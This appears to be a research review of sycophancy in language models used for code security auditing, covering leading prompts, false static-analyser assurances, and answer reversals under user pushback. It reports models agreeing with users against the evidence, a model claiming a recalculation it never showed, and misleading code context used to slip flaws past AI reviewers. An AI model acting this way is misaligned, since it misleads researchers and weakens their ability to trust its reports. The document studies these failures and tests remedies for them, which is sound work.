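Suppose a researcher believes that every caller of `copy_name` limits the length to 256 bytes, and asks the model to show three of the many callers. To use invented numbers, say the researcher starts out 50% confident, and that half the callers limit the length if the belief is false. If the model picks callers at random, each one that limits the length doubles the odds that the belief is true, so three of them bring the odds to 8 to 1, or 89%. If the model picks callers that fit the belief, the researcher will see three that limit the length whether or not the belief is true, and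 should stay at 50%. A researcher who wrongly assumes that the choice was random will still arrive at 89%.

In the general version, a user has seen some data d₀ and gives each hypothesis h a probability p(h | d₀). The user picks one hypothesis, h\*, with that probability and tells the model. The model replies with an example d₁ drawn from those one would expect if h\* were true. The user then applies Bayes' rule:

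p(h | d₀, d₁) = p(d₁ | h) p(h | d₀) / Σ p(d₁ | h′) p(h′ | d₀)

The average result is this multiplied by the probability of seeing each d₁, summed over every possible d₁. That probability is Σ p(d₁ | h\*) p(h\* | d₀), because the model drew the example from the user's own hypothesis. It equals the denominator, so the two cancel, and the remaining terms sum to p(h | d₀), the probability the user started with. If people gave the truth a 30% chance on average before talking to the model, they still give it 30% on average afterwards, however long they talk. But each person sees one fitting example after another and becomes surer of a particular hypothesis. Examples drawn from the real world would instead lead them to the truth, as long as it was among the hypotheses they were considering.

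The user in this argument has no confirmation bias and makes only one mistake, which is to treat the model's examples as a fair sample. Experts can make that mistake too, and skill at interpreting each example does not correct it.

Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 members of the public, using a version of a classic puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to guess the rule behind them, which was that all three are even. Many people guess something narrower, such as "goes up by two". In each of three rounds, participants gave their guess to a chatbot based on GPT-5.1, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and received another sequence.

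| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| From a random list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| As GPT-5.1 does by default | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People who received random sequences found the rule five times as often as those who used the default chatbot. Their confidence fell sharply, which was appropriate for most of them because they had not found the rule. More of them quit before giving a final rating (16%, compared with 2% of those who received fitting sequences), but this difference is too small to explain the gap in discovery.

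The experiment is weaker evidence that the default chatbot was being sycophantic. Batista and Griffiths infer that it behaved like the chatbot instructed to fit people's guesses, because it did about as badly. But a chatbot that ignored the guesses and continued 2, 4, 6 with the obvious 8, 10, 12 would produce much the same results. They could have tested this by having the default chatbot choose sequences without seeing the guesses. The comparison between fitting and contradicting sequences was also inconclusive for discovery of the rule (p = 0.14), although the effect on confidence was clear.

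Participants spent about five minutes on the puzzle and could consult only the chatbot. A vulnerability researcher can open the code and use an ordinary search tool to list the callers of `copy_name`, regardless of what anyone believes about them. This protects the researcher only if they also read callers the model didn't pick out.

### Leaving the expectation out

Asking a neutral question stops the model from echoing the user's opinion, but doesn't make it better at reading code. When asked neutrally, GPT-4o-mini went back to flagging nearly everything.

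Leaving the context in and telling the model to ignore it has had mixed results. Both framing studies show that attackers could use misleading context to get vulnerable code past an automated reviewer, and both tested remedies. In the tests by Shahriar and colleagues, misleading context made GPT 5.2 change 33% of its correct detections to "safe", and a detailed instruction to disregard everything except the code cut this to 9%. The figure fell from 45% to 6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only from 93% to 88% for LLaMA 4, and it rose from 16% to 25% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

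Mitropoulos and colleagues had more success with removing the context. With Claude Code, an agent that reviews code by itself, deleting the misleading description of a change recovered 11 of 16 missed flaws, and adding an instruction to ignore any remaining context recovered four more. With GitHub Copilot, an instruction alone recovered all 12 missed flaws. These figures are probably too high, because the team tried the remedies only on cases where the model had just failed. Models' answers vary between attempts, so asking again with the same description might have recovered some of the flaws. Every change in the tests was also meant to reintroduce a known flaw, so a remedy that made the models reject every change would have scored perfectly. The studies of neutral prompts show that this is a real possibility.

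Another approach is to make the model list its evidence before giving a verdict. Fahad, Asif and Tawhid (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Sycophancy in Code Smell Detection Using Evidence-Guided Reasoning Prompts*, tried this with two small models on code smells, which are design faults such as overlong methods. In one of their prompts, the user was "100% confident" that the code was clean and asked the model to confirm it by answering "none". The models changed between 41% and 73% of their answers, depending on the model and the type of fault. Because the prompt also told the models what to answer, these high rates may reflect instruction-following rather than sycophancy.

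Many of the changes were also improvements. For one type of fault, Qwen2.5-Coder answered "none" every time, which changed 73% of its answers. It must therefore have flagged 73% of the samples when asked neutrally, although only about 18% of the samples in the collection had a fault.

The remedy was a prompt that labelled the user's comment as an unverified claim and had the model work through a checklist of signs before deciding. Qwen then found 56% of oversized classes, compared with 6% when the user confidently said there were none. Fahad and colleagues do not report how many it found when asked neutrally, so the checklist may have done no better than leaving the comment out. The checklist is still worth trying, because the researcher can check the evidence the model lists.

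Removing context can also remove useful information. Shahriar and colleagues point out that the description of a change may explain its purpose and assumptions that are not visible in the code. They suggest withholding the description when the model judges security and supplying it when the model judges whether the code does what its author intended, though they have not tested this. A researcher working on one function could keep much of the useful context by pasting in the caller of `copy_name` instead of saying that the caller checks the length. The model could then read the check, which the researcher may have misread.

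## Models given false assurances and false alarms about code

A researcher who tells a model "the caller checks the length" is making a claim about the code that may be wrong. In *Trusting the Tool*, a preprint of October 2026, Liu and Gao tested how models respond when false claims of this kind seem to come from a static analyser, a tool that examines code without running it. For each risky operation in a function, such as reading from an array, the analyser writes a note listing the conditions that the function guarantees at that point and any that it fails to guarantee. Liu and Gao built their own analyser so that they would know which notes were true.

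The functions came in pairs from PrimeVul, a public collection of C and C++ code. Each pair contains a function with a known vulnerability and the same function after its developers fixed it, so a model that understands the flaw should call the first vulnerable and the second safe. The main set had 187 pairs from 60 projects. Three more sets, used mostly to test remedies, brought the total to 916.

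### A video parser with true and false notes

One pair comes from gpac, an open-source program for processing audio and video. Simplified, the lines that matter are:

```c
/* vulnerable version */
if (pps_id > 255)                     /* line 11 */
    return -1;                        /* line 12 */
use(avc->pps[pps_id]);

/* patched version: line 11 becomes */
if ((pps_id < 0) || (pps_id > 255))
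```

The program uses `pps_id` as an array index. The vulnerable version rejects values above 255 but accepts negative ones, which point to memory before the start of the array. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) lists a flaw of this kind in gpac, where a negative `pps_id` gets past the check and crashes the program (*CVE-2021-30022*, 2021).

In paraphrase, a model could receive any of these notes about the array access:

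| Note | Version of the function | Content |
|---|---|---|
| True | Vulnerable | `pps_id` is at most 255, but may be negative |
| False assurance | Vulnerable | Line 12 checks that `pps_id` is at least 0 |
| True | Patched | `pps_id` is between 0 and 255 |
| False alarm | Patched | Nothing stops `pps_id` from being negative |

A model can refute both false notes by reading the function. Line 12 contains only `return -1`, and line 11 of the patched version rejects negative numbers.

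Liu and Gao showed models a function under one of six conditions: with no notes, all the true notes, only the true notes about operations that the fix affected, only true warnings about other operations, false assurances, or false alarms. The false assurances applied to 83 vulnerable functions and the false alarms to 97 patched ones. Eleven model configurations from four Chinese companies performed 16,572 audits, though only two went through all six conditions.

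### What the notes did to the verdicts

Showing all of the true notes raised accuracy by only 2 percentage points in each of the two configurations tested (95% confidence intervals −3 to +7 and −2 to +7). Notes about the operations that the fix affected raised it by 6 points for deepseek-chat (−1 to +12). All of these gains could be due to chance.

To measure the effect of false notes, Liu and Gao compared them with true notes about the same operations. These are the results for the first four configurations, with intervals in brackets:

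| | Vulnerable functions flagged: true notes → false assurances | Change in points | Patched functions cleared: true notes → false alarms | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepseek-chat | 75% → 64% | −11 (−18 to −4) | 67% → 79% | +12 (+4 to +19) |
| deepseek-flash, reasoning | 87% → 90% | +4 (−4 to +11) | 37% → 55% | +18 (+6 to +30) |
| deepseek-v4-pro, reasoning | 97% → 83% | −14 (−28 to −3) | 29% → 32% | +4 (−14 to +21) |
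| qwen-plus | 88% → 87% | −1 (−8 to +7) | 31% → 39% | +7 (−3 to +18) |

False assurances made deepseek-chat miss real flaws, but false alarms made it more accurate, apparently because it looked at the operation in question and found the supposedly missing check. The deepseek-v4-pro result is based on 29 functions. The model's answer changed on four of them, which was not statistically significant in an exact test (p = 0.125).

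False assurances significantly lowered detection in four of the seven newer models tested next, by 19 points for glm-5.2 and kimi-k3, 14 for qwen3.7-flash and 13 for qwen3.7-max. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the eleven configurations. In tests by Doria and colleagues, kimi-k3 was one of the three best models at analysing whole programs, so skill at the work does not seem to rule out being misled. However, kimi-k3 ran with its reasoning switched off in this experiment.

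The 19-point effect is the largest of eleven, and the largest of many noisy results is usually an overestimate. When Liu and Gao pooled the function sets for the two models they had tested most, false assurances lowered detection by 8 points in each model (−13 to −3 for deepseek-chat and −13 to −2 for qwen-plus). They chose this analysis after seeing the data, but the pooled estimate is probably a better guide to the typical effect than the 19-point result.

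Even 8 points may overstate the harm of a false assurance by itself. The true notes on a vulnerable function included a warning about the flaw, and the false assurance replaced it, so the models also lost correct advice. Relevant true notes had raised deepseek-chat's detection of vulnerable functions by about 6 points compared with no notes. If that holds for the 83 functions in the comparison, losing the warning caused about half of the model's 11-point fall. A researcher deciding whether to mention the caller's check has no correct warning to withhold, so the fairer comparison is with saying nothing.

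### Why plain accuracy hides the difference

Averaging accuracy over the vulnerable and patched versions would have hidden these effects. With false notes, deepseek-chat got nine fewer of the 83 vulnerable functions right but eight more of the 67 patched ones, a net loss of one correct answer out of 150.

Separate accuracy figures are also hard to interpret for a model that flags nearly every function. It will look resistant to both false alarms and false assurances, because false alarms can add few new flags and it will still flag most vulnerable functions after a false assurance.

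Liu and Gao therefore measured how far false notes moved verdicts towards their own claim:

assurance shift = share called safe with false assurances − share called safe with true notes

alarm shift = share called vulnerable with false alarms − share called vulnerable with true notes

asymmetry = assurance shift − alarm shift

The assurance shift is measured on vulnerable functions and the alarm shift on patched ones. A negative shift means that the notes backfired, moving the model's verdicts away from what they claimed. For deepseek-chat, the assurance shift is about +8 points, which is smaller than the fall in detection because the model gave no verdict on two of the ten functions it stopped detecting. Its alarm shift is about −12, so the asymmetry is 8 − (−12) = 20 points. False assurances did not mislead deepseek-flash, but its asymmetry is still about 14 points because false alarms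 backfired so strongly.

Liu and Gao chose this measure after seeing results from the first four configurations, then wrote down a prediction before running the seven new models. The asymmetry averaged 16 points (10 to 24) and was positive in six of the seven. They published the prediction only after collecting the data, with no outside time stamp, so readers have to trust them that they wrote it before the runs.

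The measure solves less of the problem than it seems to. Apart from missing verdicts, the assurance shift is the fall in detection and the alarm shift is the fall in accuracy on patched functions, so a model that flags nearly everything still has little room to shift. Neither kind of false note had much effect on kimi-k2.6, which cleared only 22% of patched functions even with true notes. The model may ignore notes, or it may just answer "vulnerable" nearly every time.

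A positive asymmetry can also come from alarms backfiring, not only from models accepting assurances. In the first four configurations, the assurance shift averaged only +3 points and the alarm shift −10, so most of the asymmetry came from backfiring alarms. The seven new models, with shifts of +11 and −6 points, are much better evidence that false assurances mislead models.

### Whether the models checked

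The written answers suggest an explanation. The models typically responded to a false alarm by examining the flagged operation, quoting the check that guarded it and calling the note a false positive. They more often repeated a false assurance as fact. A keyword search found that deepseek-chat disputed 80% of false alarms and 28% of false assurances, but keyword searches miss some disputes. Two models also labelled a sample of answers from the DeepSeek configurations, and their estimates were 70–81% for false alarms and 43–50% for false assurances, a smaller but still clear gap. Qwen-plus was an exception, disputing 45% of false assurances and 36% of false alarms.

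Assurances might have been harder for the models to refute, since an alarm about a missing check can be refuted by pointing to one line, but showing that a check really is missing requires reading the whole function. To test this, Liu and Gao asked deepseek-chat to check the claims without judging the function. It refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms, so it could usually refute an assurance when asked, but in the audits it often did not try. Difficulty still played some part, since on 57 pairs that had both kinds of false note, it refuted every false claim about 36 of the vulnerable functions and 48 of the patched ones.

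In the same test, the checker wrongly rejected 45% of true warnings but only 2% of true assurances. A checker that rejects warnings this often will do well on false ones, so what looks like careful checking may partly be a general tendency to reject warnings.

The prompt's wording may also have contributed to the asymmetry. It described the analysis as "exact for this function's code" and the assurances as conditions "guaranteed on every path", so a model had to contradict its instructions to dispute an assurance. It described the warnings more weakly, as things the function itself does not guarantee. A test with a prompt that called the tool fallible would show how much of the models' trust came from this description.

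### Getting the models to check

Liu and Gao tried several remedies, mainly on deepseek-chat:

| Change | Functions | Detection with false assurances |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to quote the code before relying on a note | Main set | +11 points, not significant |
| Text of the cited line printed beside the note | Main set | No effect |
| All assurances removed, true and false | Main set | No effect |
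| Assurances reworded as claims to verify | Main set | 64% → 82% |
| The same rewording | New set | 38% → 45%, not significant |
| Verdict first, then the notes | Development set | +5 points |
| Claims checked in a separate call, refuted ones withheld | Development set | +6 points |
| Claims checked in a separate call, refuted ones shown | Development set | 59% → 72% |
| The same separate check | Final test set | 54% → 66% |

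Printing the cited line is the most surprising failure, because in the gpac example the model would have read the claim that line 12 checks `pps_id` right next to the line itself, `return -1;`. Removing all the assurances also failed. When the notes were true, removing them lowered detection by 10 points, because accurate statements about existing checks had helped.

Rewording seemed to work until Liu and Gao tested it on new functions. They had picked the best of four remedies using the same 83 functions they used to score it, which favours whichever remedy did well by chance. They then developed further remedies on one set of functions and tested only the best one, once, on another set.

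The separate check, which uses two calls to the model, performed best. In the first call, the model judges whether the code confirms or refutes each claim. In the second, it audits the function with the refuted claims listed as contradicted by the code. In the final test, this raised deepseek-chat's detection under false assurances by 12 points (5 to 19, p = 0.002) and left its accuracy with true notes unchanged. Qwen-plus gained 6 points under false assurances (−1 to +13), which was not significant, and its detection with true notes may have fallen by about 5 points (−11 to 0). The intervals for the two models' gains overlap a good deal, so the experiment doesn't establish that the remedy works for one model and fails for the other.

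Showing the refuted claims seemed to help more than withholding them, perhaps because the refutation is itself useful. A model shown that the code contradicts "`pps_id` is at least 0" can identify exactly where a check is missing. The separate call restored the warning that the false assurance had suppressed.

Asking the model for a verdict before showing it the notes was the only remedy that made true notes significantly more useful, by 5 points, but it did little to protect against false ones.

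### When the claim is about the caller

The statement "the caller checks the length" is harder to catch than the false notes in this experiment, because nothing inside `copy_name` contradicts it. A model that sees only `copy_name` can accept the statement or set it aside, and if it accepts it and answers "safe", it may still have read every line correctly. A separate check should return "unclear", a label that Liu and Gao allowed. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (Hu, Ahir and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach in a system that audits models' reasoning about vulnerabilities. The system looks for assumptions with no basis in the code, and warns of missing context when it cannot check a function's inputs because the caller is absent.

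Pasting in the caller makes the claim checkable, but the researcher must still pick the right claim. The caller does check a length, so a model asked whether "the caller checks the length" should confirm it, even though the code still has a buffer overflow. Safety depends on whether `len` can exceed 256. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) describes Creed, a system that works towards questions like this one by inferring what a developer was assuming and deriving the conditions under which the assumption fails. It lists those conditions for further checking, because code that runs earlier may rule them out.

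A researcher might instead tell the model that the check is missing, since the models examined alarms more closely. This is risky because deepseek-chat also rejected 45% of true warnings, and Shahriar and colleagues found that alarming prompts mostly led models to flag more code, whether or not it was vulnerable. The researcher can avoid stating either answer by asking the model to find every limit on `len` before the copy.

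Researchers can also test an alarm by running the code, but they have no equivalent test for an assurance that code is safe. In *Using LLMs to Adjudicate Static-Analysis Alerts with Error Reduction Techniques*, Klieber and colleagues (2026) had a model write programs meant to trigger reported flaws. A validity check rejected every program aimed at a false alarm, so a valid trigger was strong evidence of a real flaw.

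It is unclear how far the results apply to a researcher's own statements. The models read formal notes from a tool that the prompt called exact, and they might give more or less weight to a user's remark. They also mostly ran without reasoning and saw each function alone, whereas an agent with the whole program could read the calling code itself. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment independently.

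Real tools often give insecure code the all-clear. *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) compared the verdicts of two widely used analysers with human-validated ones on 1,080 samples of model-written code. CodeQL, one of the two, classed 80% of the samples as secure when only 61% were, so it must have passed at least 19 of every 39 insecure samples, or about half. But analysers like CodeQL mainly report problems, so their all-clear is usually the absence of a warning, whereas Liu and Gao's false assurances were explicit statements.

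The experiment also had no human participants, and people may not err in the same direction as the models. The three invented overflows that people accepted in the study by Basque and colleagues were all false alarms.

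## Models that change their answer when challenged

A researcher who thinks a model is wrong about `copy_name` will probably say so, and the model may then change its answer. In the buffer example, that would be an improvement, because the model was wrong to call the copy safe. But suppose `copy_name` began by rejecting any length above 256, and the researcher had overlooked that line. The model's answer of "safe" would be right, and changing it would be a harmful reversal. The researcher might then spend a day trying to trigger an overflow that cannot happen.

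To measure reversal under pushback, experimenters ask a question whose answer they know, object to whatever the model replies, and record the new reply. They need two rates:

harmful reversal rate = right answers abandoned / right answers challenged

correction rate = wrong answers corrected / wrong answers challenged

Tests of whether a challenge changes a model's answer also need a control, because a model asked the same thing twice may give different answers anyway. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) describes one control, which is to replay a model's committed answer with and without a line giving a fairly confident opinion. If the answer changes only when the line is there, the opinion caused the change.

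### What SycEval's percentages are shares of

In *SycEval*, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced, on 500 algebra problems and 500 medical questions. They then challenged the answers with four increasingly elaborate objections. The simplest was a statement that the model was wrong, and the others added a claim to authority, then a justification, then a citation with an abstract. A small model, Llama 3 8B, made up the supporting material. The objections supported the correct answer when the model had been wrong and an incorrect one when it had been right.

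When challenged, the models changed from wrong to right in 43.5% of the 15,345 scored replies and from right to wrong in 14.7%. The second figure understates how often the models abandoned a right answer when they had one, because the total includes replies where the model had started out wrong. The models went from wrong to right 6,679 times, so at most 15,345 − 6,679 = 8,666 of the challenges can have been to right answers. They abandoned a right answer 2,250 times, which is at least about 26% of the challenges to right answers.

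Corrections outnumbered harmful reversals by 4,853 to 531 in algebra, but by only 1,826 to 1,719 in medicine. One likely reason is that a model can check a proposed solution to an equation but can't check a medical claim in the same way. Determining whether 1,000 bytes fit into `name` is more like the algebra problems, while judging whether a bug is serious enough to count as a vulnerability, as curl's maintainers repeatedly had to do, is more like the medical questions.

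Adding accepted corrections and harmful reversals together can make a good result look bad. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* and found that SycEval ranks Gemini as the most sycophantic model, while another benchmark, ELEPHANT, ranks it as the least. They correctly take this as a sign that the benchmarks measure different behaviours. But Gemini ranked highest in SycEval because it accepted the most corrections (53.2% of its replies), even though it had the smallest share of harmful reversals (9.3%).

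### The same argument as a rebuttal and as a comparison

Developers often use models to judge which of two answers is better, and models do this fairly well. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, asked why the same models change their answers so easily when a user argues with them. They selected multiple-choice questions on which two models disagreed, with the model under test right on about half and the other model right on the rest. They then showed the tested model the other model's reasoning, either as the user's next message or side by side with its own answer in a fresh prompt.

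Seven of the eight models adopted the other answer more often when it came as a rebuttal, although the difference was not significant for DeepSeek V3. GPT-4o mini adopted it less often. GPT-4.1 abandoned 23.5% of its right answers after a rebuttal and 13.4% in the comparison. It corrected 49.0% of its wrong answers after a rebuttal and 39.7% in the comparison. In both settings, the correction rate was about 26 points higher than the abandonment rate, so presenting the other answer as a rebuttal made GPT-4.1 more likely to switch, but no better or worse at telling when it should. Shahriar and colleagues found much the same with leading prompts.

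The experiment shows that the conversation matters but doesn't show which part of it does. Training is one possible cause, since companies train models on which answers people prefer. *PARROT* (Çelebi, El Hussieni and Ezerceli, 2025) describes earlier research by Sharma and colleagues on about 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared, which found that an answer was about 6% more likely to be preferred if it matched the user's beliefs. Models may also give weight to a user's objection because doing so is often sensible, as people who bother to object may well be right more than half the time. The models couldn't have known that the objections in this experiment were right in only half the cases.

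### What a retraction is worth

A retraction feels like a confession, but it is evidence that the first answer was wrong only if the model retracts more often when it was wrong. The rule is the same as for a "yes" to a leading question:

odds that the first answer was wrong, after a retraction = odds before × (correction rate / harmful reversal rate)

Suppose the researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that the model's "safe" is wrong, or odds of 1 to 1. If a model behaved on code as GPT-4.1 did after a full rebuttal, a retraction would raise those odds to 49.0 / 23.5 = 2.1 to 1, or a 68% chance. The table repeats this calculation for other ways of objecting, using Kim and Khashabi's rates. Its last two columns show the resulting chance that the first answer was wrong.

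| Model and challenge | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | If the model gives way | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4.1** | | | | |
| Side-by-side comparison | 13.4% | 39.7% | 75% | 41% |
| Rebuttal with full reasoning | 23.5% | 49.0% | 68% | 40% |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C." | 10.2% | 33.1% | 76% | 43% |
| "The answer should be C." | 46.6% | 82.1% | 64% | 25% |
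| **Llama 3.3 70B** | | | | |
| Side-by-side comparison | 43.4% | 69.7% | 62% | 35% |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C." | 88.9% | 98.9% | 53% | 9% |
| "The answer should be C." | 97.5% | 97.8% | 50% | 47% |

Llama changed its answer nearly every time after a casual objection, so these retractions are almost no evidence that the first answer was wrong. It rarely refused to change its answer after "Are you sure?" (fewer than 30 times), but when it did refuse, it had almost always been right.

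The flat assertion "The answer should be C" led GPT-4.1 to retract its answer far more often than any other challenge, and those retractions were the least informative. Kim and Khashabi conclude that casual assertiveness can persuade a model more than reasoning does. The wording may explain part of this, because only their formal rebuttals included an instruction to consider the model's earlier analysis. A model could also treat "the answer should be C" as an instruction about what to output.

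Researchers who object have usually already formed a view. If a researcher is 80% sure that the model is wrong, flatly states what the answer should be, and GPT-4.1 then switches to that answer, the switch justifies raising the researcher's confidence only to about 88%.

A retraction can also reach the right verdict for a wrong reason. Suppose the researcher says that the caller never checks the length, and the model agrees and now calls the copy unsafe. The verdict is right, but the caller does check a length. Kim and Khashabi found that models seldom apologised and instead altered or discarded their earlier reasoning to fit the user's. In an example from *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Claude Haiku 4.5 had worked through 54 rounds of an arithmetic puzzle and reached an answer on the correct side. When a user disagreed fairly confidently, it announced a recalculation, showed none, and gave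 a new, wrong value. So the wording of a retraction doesn't prove that the model rechecked its answer. A researcher can use a retraction that names something they can check, such as a 1,000-byte packet that passes the caller's test.

### Newer models, and the missing test on code

Newer models accept false claims less often, at least in some tests. Çelebi and colleagues gave 22 models 1,302 multiple-choice questions, each with and without a false claim written as if by an expert, such as an experienced physician who is confident that option B is correct. GPT-4 adopted the false answer in 80% of cases, GPT-5 in 4%, and GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in no more than 11%. The claim came with the question, so the test did not measure whether models change an answer they have already given.

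GPT-4.1 looks robust in that test, but in Kim and Khashabi's it abandoned 46.6% of its correct answers when the user asserted a different one. They used questions on which models disagreed, which were probably harder, and the user objected after the model had answered. A low sycophancy score on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model will stand by its correct answers in a long argument about unfamiliar code.

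Models from 2026 still sometimes change their answer when challenged. In another example from *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Claude Sonnet 5 had judged in all 21 trial runs that it was morally acceptable for someone to pour water on an open wound to clean it, but it changed its answer to "wrong" in response to one line of fairly confident opinion. Both examples were selected because the model changed its answer, so they don't show how often this happens.

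Anthropic used an automatic classifier on real conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance and found sycophancy in 9% of them, rising to 25% for relationships and 38% for spirituality (figures quoted by the programmer and blogger Simon Willison, 2026). The classifier's criteria included whether Claude held its position when challenged. Questions about personal guidance rarely have a known right answer, so the figures cannot be used to separate harmful reversals from corrections.

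Nobody seems to have published separate rates for how often models change correct and incorrect vulnerability verdicts when challenged. The tests on code that *Trusting the Tool* reviews all supply the misleading context before the model answers, in a description, a comment or a tool's report. One found that comments with invented safety claims helped vulnerable code evade models, but another, on 100 samples, found that hostile comments had no significant effect on the most advanced models. A test of pushback would be easy to build from pairs of vulnerable and patched functions like those Liu and Gao used. An experimenter would ask for a verdict on each function, object to it, and compare both rates.

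### Whether experts are more exposed

Experts might be worse off than novices when they challenge a model's answer. They can give detailed reasons and they sound authoritative, and either could make the model change its answer when it should not.

Kim and Khashabi's results support the claim that more detailed objections change more answers. Across the eight models, an objection that stated only another answer overturned 16.4% of right answers. The figure rose to 34.3% when the objection included half of the reasoning and to 45.2% when it included all of it. The quality of the argument also mattered. When another model graded 319 pairs of arguments on a 25-point scale, successful rebuttals scored on average 0.9 points higher than the original answers, and unsuccessful ones scored 2.6 points lower. This is somewhat reassuring, but an expert who is wrong will often have a good argument.

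The counterargument is that experts tend to be right when they object. Detailed reasons also raised the correction rate from 31.7% to 66.4%, so the outcome depends on how often the objections are right. Suppose novices state only their answer and are wrong in half of their disputes with the model. In 100 disputes, they would cause about 8 harmful reversals (50 × 0.164) and 16 corrections (50 × 0.317). Experts who give full reasons and are wrong in only 10 of 100 disputes would cause about 5 harmful reversals (10 × 0.452) and 60 corrections (90 × 0.664). They would cause more harmful reversals than the novices only if they were wrong in more than about 18 of 100 disputes.

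That threshold is crucial, but no experiment has measured how often vulnerability researchers are right when they dispute a model's answer. They probably clear it easily on familiar code, but this is much less certain on an unfamiliar parser, where they are most likely to ask for help. All the objections in these experiments came from models or templates, so nobody has yet tested how models respond to objections written by experts.

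There is only weak evidence that models defer more to users who claim expertise. In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) gave 14 open-weight models about 42,000 factual questions, adding a right or wrong opinion in 21 wordings. Whether the user claimed to be an expert in the field, an expert in another field or no expert at all changed accuracy by at most two percentage points. How sure the user sounded made much more difference. They summarise *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) as similarly finding that users' opinions overrode models' knowledge regardless of the expertise the users claimed.

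Attributing a wrong answer to another expert in the field lowered accuracy by 16 points, more than any claim about the user's own expertise did. The largest drop Seo and colleagues report, 29 points, came from telling the model "We think the answer is X" and asking what "we" think it is. That drop is hard to count as sycophancy, because X was the correct answer to the question of what "we" think.

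These were short trivia and science questions, and Seo and colleagues suggest that authority matters more where the answer is open to dispute. Many questions in dementia care are, and *When AI Tells You What You Want to Hear* (2026), a study of that field, warns that authoritative phrasing by nurses may lower the quality of a model's guidance. If the same holds in security research, a researcher's standing would have little effect on a model's answer about whether 1,000 bytes fit into a 256-byte buffer, but more on its answer about how severe the bug is.

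Fanous and colleagues found that objections with a citation caused the most harmful reversals and the fewest corrections, while the simplest objections caused the most corrections. The citations were fabricated, so this result doesn't show that experts should withhold real evidence. A small model invented the supporting material, which may have made correct objections less convincing. A researcher who quotes the line `char name[256]` instead gives the model something it can check.

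Experts seem to be exposed to sycophancy through the detail they supply and the certainty they express, and hardly at all through their credentials. A novice who sounds certain gets the same deference. Certainty would be harmless if people were surest when they were right, but Tufano and colleagues found that more experienced code reviewers were more confident without being detectably better at finding the planted issues.

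### Whether people notice

*Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people can tell when a model is merely agreeing with them, which would let them discount its agreement. The participants were 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning. Each student had 10 to 15 minutes to repair each of two faulty training programs, with four planted errors apiece, and wrote down some suspicions before starting. Students used a GPT-4.1 chatbot instructed to validate their beliefs for one program, and a GPT-4.1 chatbot without that instruction for the other.

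The team scored the repaired programs from 0% (no improvement) to 100% (every error fixed). Students averaged 49% with the ordinary chatbot and 5% with the agreeable one (p = 0.003). They brought misconceptions to both at similar rates and relied on both about equally. By the team's coding, students spent 47% of their work with the agreeable chatbot following unhelpful advice, compared with 3% with the ordinary one. One student who got stuck after following such advice said, "when I don't know, I just follow the chatbot".

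The gap is probably larger than it would be with ordinary products, because a hidden step compared each student's message with the list of planted errors and passed any misconceptions it found to the chatbot. The ordinary chatbot therefore had more information than a normal model would, and the other chatbot was instructed to withhold that information.

Afterwards, 17 of the 24 students (71%) could not describe any difference in how readily the two chatbots agreed, and they rated both as equally helpful and reliable. Several blamed their own questions for the poor results. Familiarity with machine learning did not predict who noticed the difference. This is only weak evidence against the idea that expertise protects users, because everyone in the sample was a novice and their knowledge varied little. One participant thought that people well versed in a field would easily spot wrong information,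 but that still needs testing.

A correction from the model doesn't always help either. Bo and colleagues describe a student who told the ordinary chatbot that the program was not overfitting (learning its training examples too closely). The chatbot correctly disagreed, but the student ignored it and later rated it unreliable. A company that trains its models on such ratings would reward them for agreeing with users.

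Tone affects whether people trust a model that changes its position. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2025), an experiment presented at the CHI conference in 2026, 224 people discussed self-driving cars with one of four chatbots. The chatbot either adapted its stance to the participant's or kept to a balanced view, and its tone was either complimentary or neutral. Adapting its stance made a complimentary chatbot seem less authentic and reduced people's trust in it, but made a neutral chatbot seem more authentic and increased their trust. According to the University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* (2026), participants noticed the change of position much less when the chatbot didn't compliment them.

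A model that drily concedes a point about a length check is closer to the neutral chatbot, so researchers who pride themselves on seeing through flattery may be watching for the wrong sign. The result may not apply to security research, though. The experiment measured how much people said they trusted the chatbot, and it used opinions about self-driving cars, which can't be checked the way a researcher can check a concession against the code.

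### Getting a more useful reply to an objection

Telling a model not to be sycophantic is an unreliable remedy. In tests of six models reported in *SWAY* (2026), this instruction sometimes made sycophancy worse, while a prompt that led the model through counterfactual reasoning brought it close to zero in most cases. The tests covered moral judgements, preferences and debates, where it is hard to tell when a changed answer is a mistake.

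*Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, found that models were substantially more sycophantic in reply to statements than to questions. Sycophancy also rose steadily with the certainty the user expressed and was stronger when users wrote "I". Turning the statement into a question before the model answered reduced sycophancy more reliably than an instruction against it. A researcher could therefore replace "I'm sure this overflows" with "what is the largest `len` that can reach the copy?", which asks for a number the researcher can check.

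Kim and Khashabi recommend opening a new session and presenting the disagreement to the model as a comparison. For GPT-4.1, this cut harmful reversals from 23.5% to 13.4% but also led to fewer corrections. The new session should contain both arguments. Fanous and colleagues sent half of their objections as stand-alone messages, without the earlier conversation. In algebra, these led to harmful reversals in 8.1% of replies, compared with 3.5% for objections made within the conversation.

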